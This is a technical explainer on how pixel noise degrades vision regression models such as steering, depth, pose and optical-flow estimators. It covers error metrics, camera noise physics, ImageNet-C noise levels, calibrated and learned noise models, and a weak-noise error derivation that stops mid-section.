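# How Image Noise Degrades Vision Models: Error Growth in Regression Tasks and the Limits of Clean-Data Accuracy

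## What does it mean to test a vision model's numerical predictions under noise?

A computer vision model computes an output from an image. In classification the output is a label, such as "pedestrian" or "traffic light", while in regression it is one or more continuous numbers, such as an angle, a distance or a speed. Cars, drones and robots act on such numbers, and researchers usually rank the models that produce them by their error on clean test images. Real cameras add random variation to every picture, partly because light arrives as discrete photons and partly because of the sensor's electronics. To test a model under noise, researchers imitate this variation by adding random values to the pixels of the test images, then run the model again and measure how much its error increases.

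Four regression tasks are typical. In steering-angle prediction, the model receives the view from a car's front camera and predicts the angle at which a human driver held the wheel. Monocular depth estimation produces a distance for every pixel of a single image. Object pose estimation gives an object's position and orientation relative to the camera, usually as three numbers for position and three for rotation, which a robot arm needs to grasp the object. Optical flow estimation takes two successive video frames and produces a motion vector for each pixel. *RobustSpring* (Oei, Schmalfuss and colleagues, 2025) defines optical flow as the true motion of the visible surfaces, projected onto the image.

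Whether a task counts as regression is partly the designer's choice. The driving network in *CARIL* (2025) outputs the steering angle both as a number and as probabilities for a set of steering bins. Voigt and Surmann (2026), in *A 360-Degree Vision Dataset for Learning Yaw Control on GPS-Denied Micro-UAVs*, used one set of images for both classification and regression, to turn a small drone towards open space. Their best classifier chose correctly between left, straight and right on 92% of test images. Their best regression model, which predicted headings over a 120° range, missed by about 10° on average.

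### Error measures

For n test images with true answers yᵢ and predictions ŷᵢ, the two commonest measures are the mean absolute error (MAE) and the root-mean-square error (RMSE):

MAE = (1/n) Σ |ŷᵢ − yᵢ|

RMSE = √[(1/n) Σ (ŷᵢ − yᵢ)²]

MAE and RMSE are both in the unit of the output, such as degrees or metres, but RMSE gives more weight to large misses. Four errors of 1° give an MAE and an RMSE of 1°. Three perfect predictions and one miss of 4° give the same MAE, but an RMSE of 2°. *SoccerNet 2025 Challenges Results* (2025), a report on a football-video contest, ranked depth models by RMSE and noted this sensitivity to large deviations. Voigt and Surmann's drone model had an MAE of 10.15° and an RMSE of 15.28°. The ratio of RMSE to MAE is 1.5, compared with about 1.25 for normally distributed errors, which is a sign of occasional large misses. Voigt and Surmann trace these misses to views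 in which the drone faces a wall and nothing in the image shows which way to turn.

Optical flow predictions are arrows, and evaluators score them by end-point error, the distance in pixels between the tips of the predicted and true arrows, averaged over the image. For pose, evaluators usually measure rotation and translation errors separately. *Depth2Pose* (2026), a benchmark that evaluates depth models by the camera poses computed from their output, uses the larger of the two errors as the overall score.

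In depth estimation, an error of half a metre matters more at close range than far away. The absolute relative depth error divides each pixel's error by the true distance before averaging, |z − ẑ| / z in the notation of *Toward A Better Understanding of Monocular Depth Evaluation* (2025). An error of 0.5 m counts as 25% at 2 m and 1% at 50 m.

None of these measures allows a comparison between tasks with different units. For that, researchers use R², the share of the variation in the true answers that the model accounts for:

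R² = 1 − Σ (ŷᵢ − yᵢ)² / Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)²

where ȳ is the mean of the true answers. A perfect model scores 1, a model that always outputs the mean scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. The driving model in *A Unified Perception-Language-Action Framework for Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2025) had an MAE of 0.39 m/s for speed and 2.52° for steering, two figures with no common scale. Its R² was 0.923 for speed and 0.537 for steering, so it was far better at speed. In the drone example, an R² of 0.81 beside an RMSE of 15.28° implies that always guessing the mean heading would have given an RMSE of about 35°.

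R² can be misleading because it depends on how varied the test set is. The same RMSE gives a low R² on a straight motorway and a high one on a winding road. Some authors also compute a slightly different quantity. *Towards Closing the Domain Gap with Event Cameras* (Sevinc, Wu and Cruz, 2025) reports the explained variance, 1 − Var(ŷ − y) / Var(y), and notes that it is often called R². Explained variance ignores any constant offset, so a model that steered exactly 10° too far left in every image would get a perfect 1. This matters under noise, which can shift a model's outputs to one side as well as scatter them.

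### Noise levels and their units

Additive noise e adds a random value to each pixel of an image x, giving x + e. In the simplest version, white Gaussian noise, each added value is an independent draw from the same normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the noise level. About two thirds of the pixels change by less than σ, and about 95% by less than 2σ.

The effect of a given σ depends on how bright the image is. The signal-to-noise ratio accounts for this, and one common definition is the mean pixel value divided by σ. With pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white) and σ = 0.1, a mid-grey area at 0.5 has a ratio of 5, and a dark area at 0.1 has a ratio of 1. Engineers often convert the ratio to decibels by taking 20 times its base-10 logarithm, which gives about 14 dB for the mid-grey area and 0 dB for the dark one.

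Noise levels can be confusing to compare because papers report them in different units. Image files store brightness as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and most vision software rescales these to the range 0 to 1. Multiplying σ on the 0–1 scale by 255 converts it to grey levels. Some papers give the variance, σ², which must be multiplied by 255², or 65,025. A variance of 0.01 on the 0–1 scale therefore means σ = 0.1, or about 25 grey levels. Voigt and Surmann rescale pixels to run from −1 to 1. That range is twice as wide, so a σ of 0.1 on it equals 0.05 on the 0–1 scale.

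| Noise as stated | σ (0–1 scale) | Variance (0–1 scale) | σ in grey levels (0–255) |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 2.6 |
| σ = 25 grey levels | 0.098 | 0.0096 | 25 |
| Variance 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 25.5 |
| σ = 0.115, the Gaussian noise of Oei and colleagues | 0.115 | 0.013 | 29 |
| Variance 0.1 | 0.316 | 0.1 | 81 |

Confusing the standard deviation (σ) of noise with its variance can change the meaning of a result. In *Depth Matters*, Clement, Farsang and colleagues (2025) tested networks that steer a model car using colour and depth images, then added Gaussian noise to the input. Of the four controllers that had managed five laps without noise, three crashed with it. The paper gives the noise as "a variance of 0.1" in one place and as a variance of "σ=0.1" in another. On the 0–1 pixel scale, a variance of 0.1 means a standard deviation of 81 grey levels, which hides much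 of the picture, while a σ of 0.1 means about 25, which leaves the picture easy to recognise.

Image noise is different from label noise, which consists of mistakes in the answers a model learns from. Random image noise also differs from an adversarial perturbation, because it does not depend on the model, while an attacker computes the perturbation to disrupt a particular model's predictions as much as possible. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019), an influential study of image classifiers, describes this second difference as one between average-case and worst-case performance.

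### The error curve and three ways to summarise it

An error curve plots a model's error at increasing noise levels, such as σ = 0, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.1. Its value at σ = 0 is the clean error, which ordinary benchmarks report. Every other point is an average over test images and random draws of the noise, so a careful tester uses many images or repeats the test with fresh noise.

Published tests often measure only a few points on the curve. Hendrycks and Dietterich used five severity levels for each type of image corruption. Oei and colleagues, who test models of motion and stereo depth, used only one level, because running just one of the larger models on all 20 of their corruptions produces 2.1 terabytes of data. A test at one noise level cannot detect whether two models' curves cross at another.

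To compare models, researchers boil the curve down to a single number, in one of three ways:

- the error at a fixed σ;
- the increase over the clean error, which is the error at that σ minus the clean error;
- the relative increase, which is that difference divided by the clean error.

Measuring the relative increase in error favors models that already have large errors on clean images. If noise raises one model's error from 10° to 11° and another's from 1° to 2°, both errors grow by one degree, but the relative increase is 10% for the first model and 100% for the second. The second model is still more than five times as accurate on the noisy images.

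Relative increase in error can make the less accurate model look more robust. Sevinc and colleagues compared steering models for a greyscale camera with models for an event camera, a sensor whose pixels register changes in brightness instead of brightness itself. They trained each kind on mostly daytime or mostly night-time recordings and tested it on daytime driving. This tests a change in lighting rather than noise, but the arithmetic is the same. Training mostly on night-time recordings raised the greyscale model's RMSE from 16.49° to 19.19° (16%) and the event-camera model's from 11.60° to 17.30° (49%). The greyscale model's relative increase was about a third as large, but its error was larger in both conditions.

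The absolute increase in error is also misleading here, at 2.7° for the greyscale model against 5.7° for the other. The explained variance that Sevinc and colleagues report implies that always predicting the mean angle would give an RMSE of about 21° on these images. The greyscale model's clean error was less than 5° below that, so it had little accuracy to lose. Someone choosing a model for a noisy camera should look first at the error at the noise level the camera will have. The increase over the clean error measures how much of the error is due to noise.

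### Error and prediction shift

The measures above all compare the model's output with the true answer. Prediction shift instead measures the distance between the model's output for a clean image and its output for a noisy version of the same image. Testers can therefore measure it even on images whose correct depth or motion is unknown. Oei and colleagues base their benchmark on this quantity, computing the end-point distance between the flow predicted from clean frames and the flow predicted from corrupted ones. They argue that comparing outputs with the true answer mixes accuracy with robustness, which they want to score separately.

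The same idea applies one step earlier in the computation. Many vision systems use a foundation model, a large general-purpose network that turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Smaller networks then compute depth or a class from the embedding. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how far the embedding moves under nine kinds of image change, including Gaussian noise. The squared error of the resulting depth maps was roughly a linear function of that movement.

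However, a model's prediction can shift while its error stays the same. Suppose a wall is 10 m away, and a model predicts 9 m from the clean image and 11 m from the noisy one. The error is 1 m both times, so an error curve would be flat, but the prediction has shifted by 2 m, which would affect a robot that uses it to brake. *Evaluating Robustness of Monocular Depth Estimation with Procedural Scene Perturbations* (Nugent, Wu and colleagues, 2025) therefore reports two scores for depth models, one for how much the error varies when the scene changes and one for how far the predictions move from the original one. The second is the stricter test as long as the true depth stays the same. By the triangle inequality, the error on an image can't change by more than the prediction shifts, so a small shift guarantees a stable error, but the wall example shows that the reverse isn't true.

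However, a model with a small prediction shift can still be useless. For example, a model that outputs "10 m" for every image has zero shift at every noise level. Oei and colleagues acknowledge this and pair their robustness scores with an existing accuracy benchmark. They also observe that a perfectly accurate model could score badly on shift when the corruption changes the scene itself, as falling snow does by adding moving objects. Pixel noise does not change the objects in the scene or their distances, so an ideal model would have both zero error and zero shift.

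The self-comparison is also hard to apply to depth models that output distances only up to an unknown scale and offset. Evaluators determine these two values by fitting the output to the true depth. Nugent and colleagues exclude such models from the self-comparison because, without the true depth, there is no agreed way to align the two predictions.

### How regression differs from classification

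Most research on image noise concerns classifiers, which respond to noise differently from regression models. A classifier divides the space of possible images into regions, one per label. Noise moves an image to a nearby point in that space, and the label changes only if the image crosses a decision boundary between regions. A regression model has no such regions, so any change in the input, however small, can change its output.

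Suppose noise shifts a steering network's output from 4° to 7°. In regression, the measured effect is 3°. If the designers had instead sorted angles into bins and labelled everything between −10° and 10° "straight", the label would not change and the measured effect would be zero. If the output started at 9°, the same 3° shift would change the label to "right". Over a large test set, some images always lie near a boundary, so a classifier's accuracy also declines gradually, but only those images contribute to the decline.

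Classification and regression therefore need different measures of stability. For classifiers, Hendrycks and Dietterich measure flips, the share of slightly altered images that receive a different label from the original. For regression, someone has to decide how much change in the prediction is acceptable. In *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, which concerns mathematical guarantees against adversarial perturbations, Zhang and Frank (2026) count an output as stable if it stays within a tolerance ε of the prediction for the clean input. The right ε depends on the use, since two degrees of steering error may be harmless in a car park but dangerous at motorway speed.

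In *Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization*, Nguyen and Raff (2018) argue that a regression output *must* be expected to change with any change in the input. That is reasonable for the tabular data they studied, where a different crime rate or number of rooms may well mean a different house price. It is too strong for camera noise, which changes the pixels but not the correct answer. Still, nothing in a regression model keeps the output constant when the input changes slightly. A classifier's accuracy can hold steady at noise levels that already disturb a regression output, so steady accuracy is weak evidence that a depth or steering model built on the same network would also be steady.

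## Which noise models are used, and how do they relate to a real camera?

A noise model specifies how to add random errors to pixel values. White Gaussian noise has the same distribution at every pixel, but real camera noise depends on the pixel's brightness, the sensor's electronics and the camera's image processing. The choice of model therefore determines whether test images resemble photos taken in a dimly lit room or images no camera would produce.

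### From photon to stored pixel

Most cameras today use CMOS sensors, which are grids of light-sensitive elements, one per pixel. During an exposure, photons strike each element and release electrons. The camera converts the collected charge to a voltage, amplifies it and records it as a whole number. These numbers make up the raw image, and every step in producing them adds noise.

Photons arrive at random times, so a pixel under steady light collects a different number of electrons in each exposure. This variation is called shot noise. The number of electrons follows a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of independent random events and has a variance equal to its mean. A pixel that collects 100 electrons on average has a standard deviation of √100 = 10, and one that collects 10,000 has a standard deviation of 100. The brighter pixel has more shot noise in absolute terms, but less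 relative to its signal (1% against 10%). Better electronics do not reduce shot noise, because the randomness is in the light.

The electronics add read noise. Heat frees some electrons even in complete darkness, and the circuits that amplify each pixel's charge fluctuate slightly. Engineers usually treat the total as Gaussian, because the sum of many small independent errors tends towards a normal distribution. Azzari, Borges and Foi (2018), in *Modeling and Estimation of Signal-Dependent and Correlated Noise*, point out that this argument justifies the bell shape but not the other assumptions of white Gaussian noise, which are that the errors have the same variance at every pixel and are independent between pixels.

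Row noise adds the same random offset to every pixel in a row, which shows up as horizontal stripes in dark pictures. *Physics-Guided Rectified Flow for Low-light RAW Image Enhancement* (2025) attributes it to small voltage fluctuations in the converters that read out the rows. Fixed-pattern noise varies from pixel to pixel but is the same in every picture, for example because some pixels are slightly more sensitive than others. Averaging many pictures does not remove it, but a manufacturer can measure it once and correct for it. Bhatt and Kaiser (2025), in *Closing the Real-to-Synthetic Gap with SNIC*, calibrated four cameras and found that fixed-pattern noise no longer matters in modern CMOS sensors.

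Finally, the converter rounds each voltage to the nearest step. The rounding error, or quantisation noise, is spread roughly evenly over one step, so its standard deviation is the step size divided by √12. That is 0.03% of full scale for a raw file with 1,024 levels, and 0.11% for a photograph with 256. The converter also clips readings, so those above the largest number it can store become that number and those below zero become zero.

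*Why Low-Light Cameras Go Color Blind* (2026) gives the current standard form of the resulting model: the sum of shot, read, banding (row or column) and quantisation noise. Many researchers include only shot and read noise.

### Deriving the signal-dependent Gaussian model

Shot noise and read noise together lead to a simple formula. Let F be the number of electrons that corresponds to white, a pixel value of 1. A pixel with the noise-free value x then collects F·x electrons on average. The actual count n is Poisson, so its variance is also F·x. The electronics add a Gaussian error r with a standard deviation of s electrons. The recorded pixel value is

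z = (n + r) / F

The two errors are independent, so their variances add, and dividing by F divides the variance by F²:

Var(z) = (F·x + s²) / F² = x/F + s²/F²

With a = 1/F and b = (s/F)², this is

Var(z) = a·x + b

The last step replaces the Poisson distribution with a normal distribution of the same mean and variance. The result is signal-dependent Gaussian noise: z = x + √(a·x + b) · ε, where ε comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The term a·x is the variance of the shot noise, and b is the variance of the read noise. Setting a to zero gives white Gaussian noise.

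For example, a pixel that saturates at 10,000 electrons and is half full holds 5,000 electrons, with shot noise of √5,000 ≈ 71 electrons, or 0.7% of full scale. At one sixteenth of the exposure, it collects about 312 electrons, with shot noise of about 18. To restore the brightness, the camera raises its gain (the ISO setting), which multiplies both signal and noise by 16. The noise becomes about 283 electrons on the original scale, or 2.8% of full scale, which is four times (√16) as large as before. White now corresponds to only 625 electrons, so a rises from 0.0001 to 0.0016.

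If the read noise is 3 electrons, it equals 0.48% of full scale at one sixteenth of the exposure. This raises the total noise for the mid-grey pixel only slightly, from 2.83% to 2.87%. A dark pixel at x = 0.01 collects about six electrons, so its read noise is larger than its shot noise, and the two combined are more than half of the signal. In general, read noise exceeds shot noise in pixels that collect fewer than s² electrons, which is nine here.

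The formula closely matches measurements from a phone sensor. Azzari and colleagues photographed two bananas 30 times at ISO 1250 with a Samsung sensor of a type found in the Galaxy S8. From a single picture, they estimated a = 0.0043 and b = 0.000058. With these values, white corresponds to about 230 electrons, and the noise in a mid-grey area is 4.7% of full scale, or 12 grey levels. For pixels with a mean value of 0.3, the formula predicts a variance of 0.0014, the same as they measured across the 30 pictures. At 0.7, it predicts 0.0031, and they measured 0.0029.

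### When the Gaussian approximation fails

The normal distribution approximates the Poisson poorly when a pixel collects very few photons. At a mean of 0.5 electrons, 61% of pixels record none, whereas a normal distribution with the same mean and variance would give 24% of them a negative count. The mismatch shrinks quickly as the mean rises, and Azzari and colleagues judge the approximation relatively good at a mean of only five.

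Wei, Fu and colleagues (2020), in *A Physics-based Noise Formation Model for Extreme Low-light Raw Denoising*, measured how much such details matter. They trained denoisers, networks that estimate the clean image from a noisy one, on several kinds of synthetic noise. They then tested them on real raw photographs so dark that they needed brightening by a factor of up to 300. The score was the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which rises by 10 dB when the mean squared error falls to a tenth. These are the results at 300-fold brightening:

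| Noise in the training images | PSNR on real photographs (dB) |
|---|---|
| White Gaussian | 31.0 |
| Gaussian read noise, shot noise approximated as Gaussian | 31.9 |
| Gaussian read noise, true Poisson shot noise | 33.4 |
| Heavy-tailed read noise, true Poisson shot noise | 35.7 |
| The same, with row and quantisation noise | 36.3 |
| Real noise, from pairs of photographs | 36.3 |

Using the true Poisson distribution gained 1.5 dB, but changing the read noise model gained more. In pictures taken in complete darkness with a Nikon D850, Wei and colleagues found more extreme values than a normal distribution would produce, so they replaced it with the Tukey lambda distribution, which has adjustable tails. Training a denoiser on noise from the full model worked as well as training on real data, and gave less than a third of the mean squared error of training on white Gaussian noise. These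 results are for denoising in near darkness. In daylight or moderately low light, the signal-dependent Gaussian model is already a good approximation, according to the same paper.

Clipping distorts the noise in the brightest and darkest areas at any light level. In the banana pictures, pixels with a mean of 0.95 had a variance of 0.0024, little more than half of what a·x + b predicts, because the sensor had cut off the upper part of the noise. Clipping also shifts the mean. If a black pixel receives Gaussian noise, the negative values become zero, so the mean rises to 0.4σ. At σ = 0.1, black areas become about 10 grey levels brighter, and white areas become darker by the same amount. The image loses contrast as well as gaining grain, which could shift a regression model's output consistently in one direction. *Benchmarking Denoising Algorithms* (2017) criticises earlier researchers for ignoring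 this bias when they averaged many noisy pictures to obtain a clean one.

### Stress tests and the noise levels of ImageNet-C

Many robustness tests skip the sensor and add noise directly to finished photographs. The best-known example is ImageNet-C, the set of corrupted photographs that Hendrycks and Dietterich built for testing image classifiers. Its released code, of which the software library YAMLE contains an adapted copy, defines four types of noise. In each case x is the original pixel value between 0 and 1, and the code clips the result to that range:

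- **White Gaussian noise:** x + σ·ε
- **Shot noise:** Poisson(c·x) / c, where c is the average number of photons in a white pixel
- **Speckle noise:** x + k·x·ε, so the standard deviation is proportional to the brightness
- **Impulse noise:** a share p of the values becomes 0 or 1, and the rest stay unchanged

ImageNet-C's shot noise has the same form as a sensor's, with a = 1/c and no read noise. Speckle noise is typical of radar and ultrasound images. Its closest equivalent in an ordinary camera is the error caused by differences in sensitivity between pixels, which also grows in proportion to the light. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe impulse noise as a colour version of salt-and-pepper noise and say that bit errors can cause it.

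The table lists the code's settings for the five severity levels, with the standard deviation of shot and speckle noise for a mid-grey pixel, before clipping:

| Severity | Gaussian (σ) | Shot (c) | Shot noise at mid-grey | Speckle (k) | Speckle noise at mid-grey | Impulse (p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 60 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.075 | 3% |
| 2 | 0.12 | 25 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 6% |
| 3 | 0.18 | 12 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.175 | 9% |
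| 4 | 0.26 | 5 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.225 | 17% |
| 5 | 0.38 | 3 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 27% |

These levels are far above what most cameras produce. The mildest Gaussian noise, at 8% of full scale, is 11 times the noise of the 10,000-electron pixel at full exposure and nearly three times its noise at one sixteenth of that exposure. It also exceeds the Samsung phone sensor's 4.7%. Shot noise alone would reach 8% at mid-grey only if the example camera's exposure were cut to 1/128 of full exposure.

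At the highest level of shot noise, a white pixel receives three photons on average, about 1/3,300 of the full exposure. Each colour channel then has only four possible values (0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1), and 22% of mid-grey values turn black. Gaussian noise at level 5 is also heavily clipped, which raises black areas by nearly 40 grey levels on average.

ImageNet-C is therefore a stress test. It can show which models fail first under severe damage, but testing for ordinary indoor or evening light requires lower noise levels, roughly σ = 0.01 to 0.05. The noise at a given level also depends on image size. For 32 × 32-pixel images, the code's Gaussian levels run only from 0.04 to 0.10, so level 5 there is weaker than level 2 for full-size images.

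### How image processing changes the noise

A camera puts the raw image through several steps before saving a photograph, and each of them changes the noise.

The first processing step is usually demosaicing. Each sensor pixel sits behind a red, green or blue filter and measures only one colour, so the camera estimates the other two from neighbouring pixels. A simple method fills in a missing green value by averaging four green neighbours. If the noise in those neighbours is independent, the noise in the average is half as large as in each neighbour and has a correlation of 0.5 with each of them. Azzari and colleagues found practically no noise correlation between pixels in the raw images from the Samsung sensor, which suggests that the correlation in finished phone pictures comes mainly from processing.

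Correlated noise is harder for a vision model to remove by averaging. Averaging four values halves the typical error if their errors are independent, but doesn't reduce it if the errors are identical. Testers can simulate correlated noise by blurring white noise with a filter, and can choose the filter so that the noise has the same correlations as the images. Filtering multiplies the variance by the sum of the squared filter weights, so testers have to rescale the noise to keep σ constant.

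Denoising in the camera removes fine grain more easily than broad blotches, so the remaining noise tends to be smoother. The strength of this remaining noise can also depend on the content of the picture. JPEG compression discards some of the finest variation, including noise, and adds errors of its own. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the ImageNet-C images as lightly compressed JPEGs, so even their Gaussian noise is no longer perfectly white when a model receives it.

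Gamma correction changes how the noise depends on brightness. Cameras store roughly the 1/2.2 power of the measured light, which reserves more of the available levels for dark tones. The square root, y = √x, is close to this and makes the effect easy to calculate. A small error in x changes y by that error times the slope of the curve, 1/(2√x), so

Var(y) ≈ (a·x + b) / (4x) = a/4 + b/(4x)

After gamma correction, the shot noise is a/4 at every brightness, and the read noise grows towards black. The approximation breaks down very close to black, where it would make the read noise infinite. Bright areas have the most noise in a raw image, but in the finished image the shadows often do. For the example camera at one sixteenth of the exposure, shot noise in the finished image is about 2% of full scale, even before denoising, so the comparison with ImageNet-C's 8% still holds.

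This calculation suggests that in a well-lit finished photograph, a constant σ may describe the effect of brightness on noise better than a·x + b does with a and b taken from the raw image. White Gaussian noise still misses the correlation between pixels and the shape of the distribution, and measurements show that both matter. Song and Rodríguez Muñoz (2026), in *Parametric Gaussian Noise Mixer (PGNM)*, fitted a noise model to finished photographs from five smartphone cameras, then removed one part at a time. When they dropped the correlation between neighbouring pixels, the model's error in spatial correlation became nearly seven times as large. A 5 × 5 pixel filter was enough to restore the correlation, so it extends over only a few pixels. The real noise was also skewed and had heavy tails, and when they assumed Gaussian noise with the correct mean and variance at each brightness, the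 error in the distribution more than doubled.

Researchers often apply the raw-sensor formula to finished photographs anyway. In *Residual Contrastive Learning for Image Reconstruction*, Dong, Maggioni and colleagues (2021) added signal-dependent Gaussian noise to three public image collections, including PASCAL VOC, which consists of ordinary photographs. They drew new values of a and b for every image to imitate different cameras and settings. The noise varies more than it would with a single σ, but it still depends on brightness as it would in a raw file, and errors in neighbouring pixels are independent.

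A more faithful method is to add the noise to raw data. *Making the Discrete Continuous* (2026) does this to test how well models detect people in low light. It converts raw pixel values to electrons using the sensor's gain and black level, then simulates a darker version of the same scene with the noise that the sensor model predicts. This accounts for the sensor, but later processing still varies between cameras. For this reason, *ELVIS* (2025), which generates low-light video from a sensor model, leaves out the artefacts of demosaicing, denoising and compression. Real low-light photographs include all of these effects.

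### Calibrated models

To calibrate a noise model, researchers measure a and b for a particular camera at each ISO setting. Bhatt and Kaiser photographed an evenly lit white board twice at each of many exposure times. Subtracting one picture in each pair from the other cancels everything that stays the same, including fixed-pattern noise. Half the variance of the difference is the noise variance of a single picture. These variances form a straight line when plotted against mean brightness, with slope a and intercept b.

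Many researchers read a and b from the camera's raw files instead of measuring them, since these files often contain a noise profile in the DNG format. Bhatt and Kaiser found these profiles unreliable for iPhones. The profile has one pair of values for all colours, and the value of a levels off at high ISO settings, where it should keep rising with the gain. Their own calibration of the iPhone 11 Pro produced the same plateau, because the phone smooths uniform areas even in its raw files. A blank board came out almost free of noise, while a textured scene at the same settings was clearly noisy.

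This case also shows that a good fit doesn't prove that the calibration is good. The straight line for the iPhone's main camera at ISO 3200 had an R² of 0.9995, even though the phone's smoothing suppresses noise in the kind of picture used to fit the line. Bhatt and Kaiser corrected their models with pictures of textured scenes. In tests with a denoiser, the correction cut the difference in PSNR between synthetic and real noise by 54–64%, compared with the manufacturers' profiles.

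For some sensors, they also replaced the Gaussian read noise with dark frames, which are pictures taken with no light reaching the sensor. A dark frame contains the sensor's actual heavy tails and stripes, so neither needs a formula. The benefit depends on the camera, and Bhatt and Kaiser consider a and b sufficient for professional-quality models.

### Learned models

Learned models infer the noise distribution from examples instead of assuming its form. Noise Flow (Abdelhamed, Brubaker and Brown, 2019) is a normalising flow, which passes independent Gaussian values through a chain of reversible transformations. Some of these depend on the clean image, the camera and the ISO setting. Because every transformation is reversible, the model can calculate how probable a real noise sample is, and training adjusts the transformations to make the real samples as probable as possible. One transformation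 scales the noise according to brightness, so the a·x + b model is a special case of Noise Flow. The others allow non-Gaussian shapes and correlation between pixels.

Noise Flow needs pairs of clean and noisy images for training, and clean images are hard to obtain. *Noise2NoiseFlow* (Maleky, Kousha and colleagues, 2022) removes this requirement by using two noisy pictures of the same scene. A denoiser cleans the first picture, and the result serves as the clean version of the second, and vice versa. The two pictures have independent noise, so the denoiser cannot succeed by copying its input.

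Maleky and colleagues compared the models on raw smartphone images using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the difference between two distributions and is zero if they are identical:

| Model | Divergence from real noise |
|---|---|
| White Gaussian noise | 0.482 |
| a·x + b from the camera's own profile | 0.058 |
| Noise Flow | 0.027 |
| Noise2NoiseFlow | 0.027 |

Most of the improvement comes from making the noise depend on brightness, and the learned models halve the remaining gap. However, this measure compares histograms of individual noise values, so it cannot detect whether neighbouring pixels have the right correlation.

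More recent work focuses on finished photographs, where processing makes the noise more complicated. Several new models are diffusion models, which generate noise by refining random values step by step. According to the survey by Song and Rodríguez Muñoz, RNSD (2025) takes camera settings as input, while GuidNoise (2026) imitates the noise in a single pair of clean and noisy images.

Song and Rodríguez Muñoz's own model, PGNM, is simpler and has no neural network. It first filters random Gaussian values so that they have the measured correlations between pixels and colours. A lookup table then converts each value to an error, using the distribution measured at that pixel's brightness. PGNM has 24,825 parameters for each combination of camera and ISO setting, while the largest network in their comparison has 31 million. They trained the same denoiser on noise from each source and tested it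 on real photographs. It reached a PSNR of 37.2 dB when trained on PGNM's noise, compared with 36.9 dB for the best neural model's noise and 37.9 dB for real noise. These figures come from one training run per source. PGNM also needs aligned clean and noisy pictures for every setting, and it does not model noise that follows the edges of objects.

The evidence for calibrated and learned noise models comes almost entirely from denoising. Noise realistic enough to train a denoiser is a sensible choice for testing a depth or steering model, but it may not produce the same error curve as real camera noise. The proper use of each noise model depends mainly on whether the images are raw or processed and how much light they represent.

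| Noise model | Assumptions | Parameters | Proper use |
|---|---|---|---|
| White Gaussian | Equal, independent noise at every pixel | σ | Simple stress tests and comparisons between studies |
| Signal-dependent Gaussian | Variance rises linearly with brightness; pixels are independent and collect more than a few photons | a and b for each camera and ISO setting | Raw images in daylight or moderately low light |
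| Poisson shot noise plus Gaussian read noise | As above, but valid for small photon counts | a and b | Raw images in low light |
| Full sensor model | Adds heavy-tailed read noise, row noise and quantisation | Gain, size and tail shape of the read noise, size of the row noise, step size | Raw images in near darkness |
| ImageNet-C shot noise | Photon noise only, applied to a finished photograph | c | Stress tests |
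| Speckle | Noise is proportional to brightness | k | Stress tests; radar and ultrasound images |
| Impulse | Some values become black or white, the rest stay intact | p | Bit errors and faulty pixels |
| Noise Flow, Noise2NoiseFlow | The training images represent the camera and settings under test | Network weights | Raw images from cameras in the training data |
| PGNM | Noise depends on each pixel's brightness and on a fixed pattern of correlation | 24,825 values for each camera and ISO setting | Finished photographs from a camera with clean and noisy pairs |

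## How should error grow with noise in theory?

For weak noise, the error curve depends on the model's error, slope and curvature at the clean image. For strong noise, this calculation no longer holds, but statistical theory still gives a minimum error for any model.

### The law for weak noise

Take a model f with a single output, such as a steering angle. Its input x is a list of pixel values, and the correct answer is y. Three quantities describe the model at this image:

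- the residual e = f(x) − y, which is the clean error with its sign;
- the gradient g, a list with one slope per pixel, where gᵢ is the change in the output per unit change in pixel i;
- the Hessian H, a table of second derivatives that describes how these slopes change as the pixels change.

Now add white Gaussian noise η with standard deviation σ at every pixel. A Taylor expansion approximates the new output:

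f(x + η) ≈ f(x) + g·η + ½ ηᵀHη

Subtracting y gives the new error. Squaring it and keeping terms up to the second power of the noise gives

(f(x + η) − y)² ≈ e² + 2e(g·η) + (g·η)² + e·ηᵀHη

The last step is to average over many draws of the noise. The second term averages to zero because the noise does. In the third, products of noise at different pixels also average to zero, which leaves σ²|g|², where |g| is the length of the gradient, √(Σ gᵢ²). In the fourth, only the diagonal of H remains, and its sum is the trace, tr H. The result is

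expected squared error ≈ e² + σ²(|g|² + e·tr H)

*Adding noise to the input of a model* (2011) credits this kind of expansion to Christopher Bishop, who used it in 1995 to analyse training on noisy inputs. *Learning Spin Hamiltonians from Interacting Magnon Spectra* (2026) derives it for a network that estimates one parameter of a magnetic material. Both papers apply it to the training loss, but the algebra is the same for the test error of a trained model.

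The term σ²|g|² is the variance of the output under noise. The standard deviation is therefore σ|g|, which makes |g| the noise gain. Suppose a model estimates the brightness of an evenly lit wall from one pixel. Its gradient has length 1, so noise of σ = 0.1 typically shifts its answer by 0.1. A model that averages 10,000 pixels has a slope of 1/10,000 for each pixel, so its gradient has length 0.01 and the same noise typically shifts its answer by 0.001. Both models are exactly right on a clean image. If a model has several outputs, as in pose estimation, the sum of the outputs' squared gradient lengths replaces |g|².

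The term e·tr H comes from the model's curvature. Because of curvature, the effects of upward and downward pixel changes do not cancel, and the average output shifts by ½σ²·tr H. A shift in the direction of the residual increases the error, while a shift the other way offsets part of it. For example, let e = 1°, |g| = 40° per unit of σ and σ = 0.05. The scatter in the output adds 4 to a squared error of 1, for an RMSE of 2.2°. A trace of +400 shifts the average output by 0.5° and raises the RMSE to 2.4°, while a trace of −400 lowers it to 2.0°.

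*Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization* (2024) reports that Bishop dropped the Hessian term because it is zero at the global minimum of the training loss. The same paper finds that the term matters during training when the noise is in the network's weights. Bishop's argument is weaker for test images, where residuals are rarely zero. The term still tends to be small on average if positive and negative residuals are equally common at each level of curvature. Many networks are also piecewise linear, and H is exactly zero within each piece.

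### The shape of the curve, and a crossing

Without the Hessian term, averaging over the test images gives

RMSE(σ) ≈ √(c² + G²σ²)

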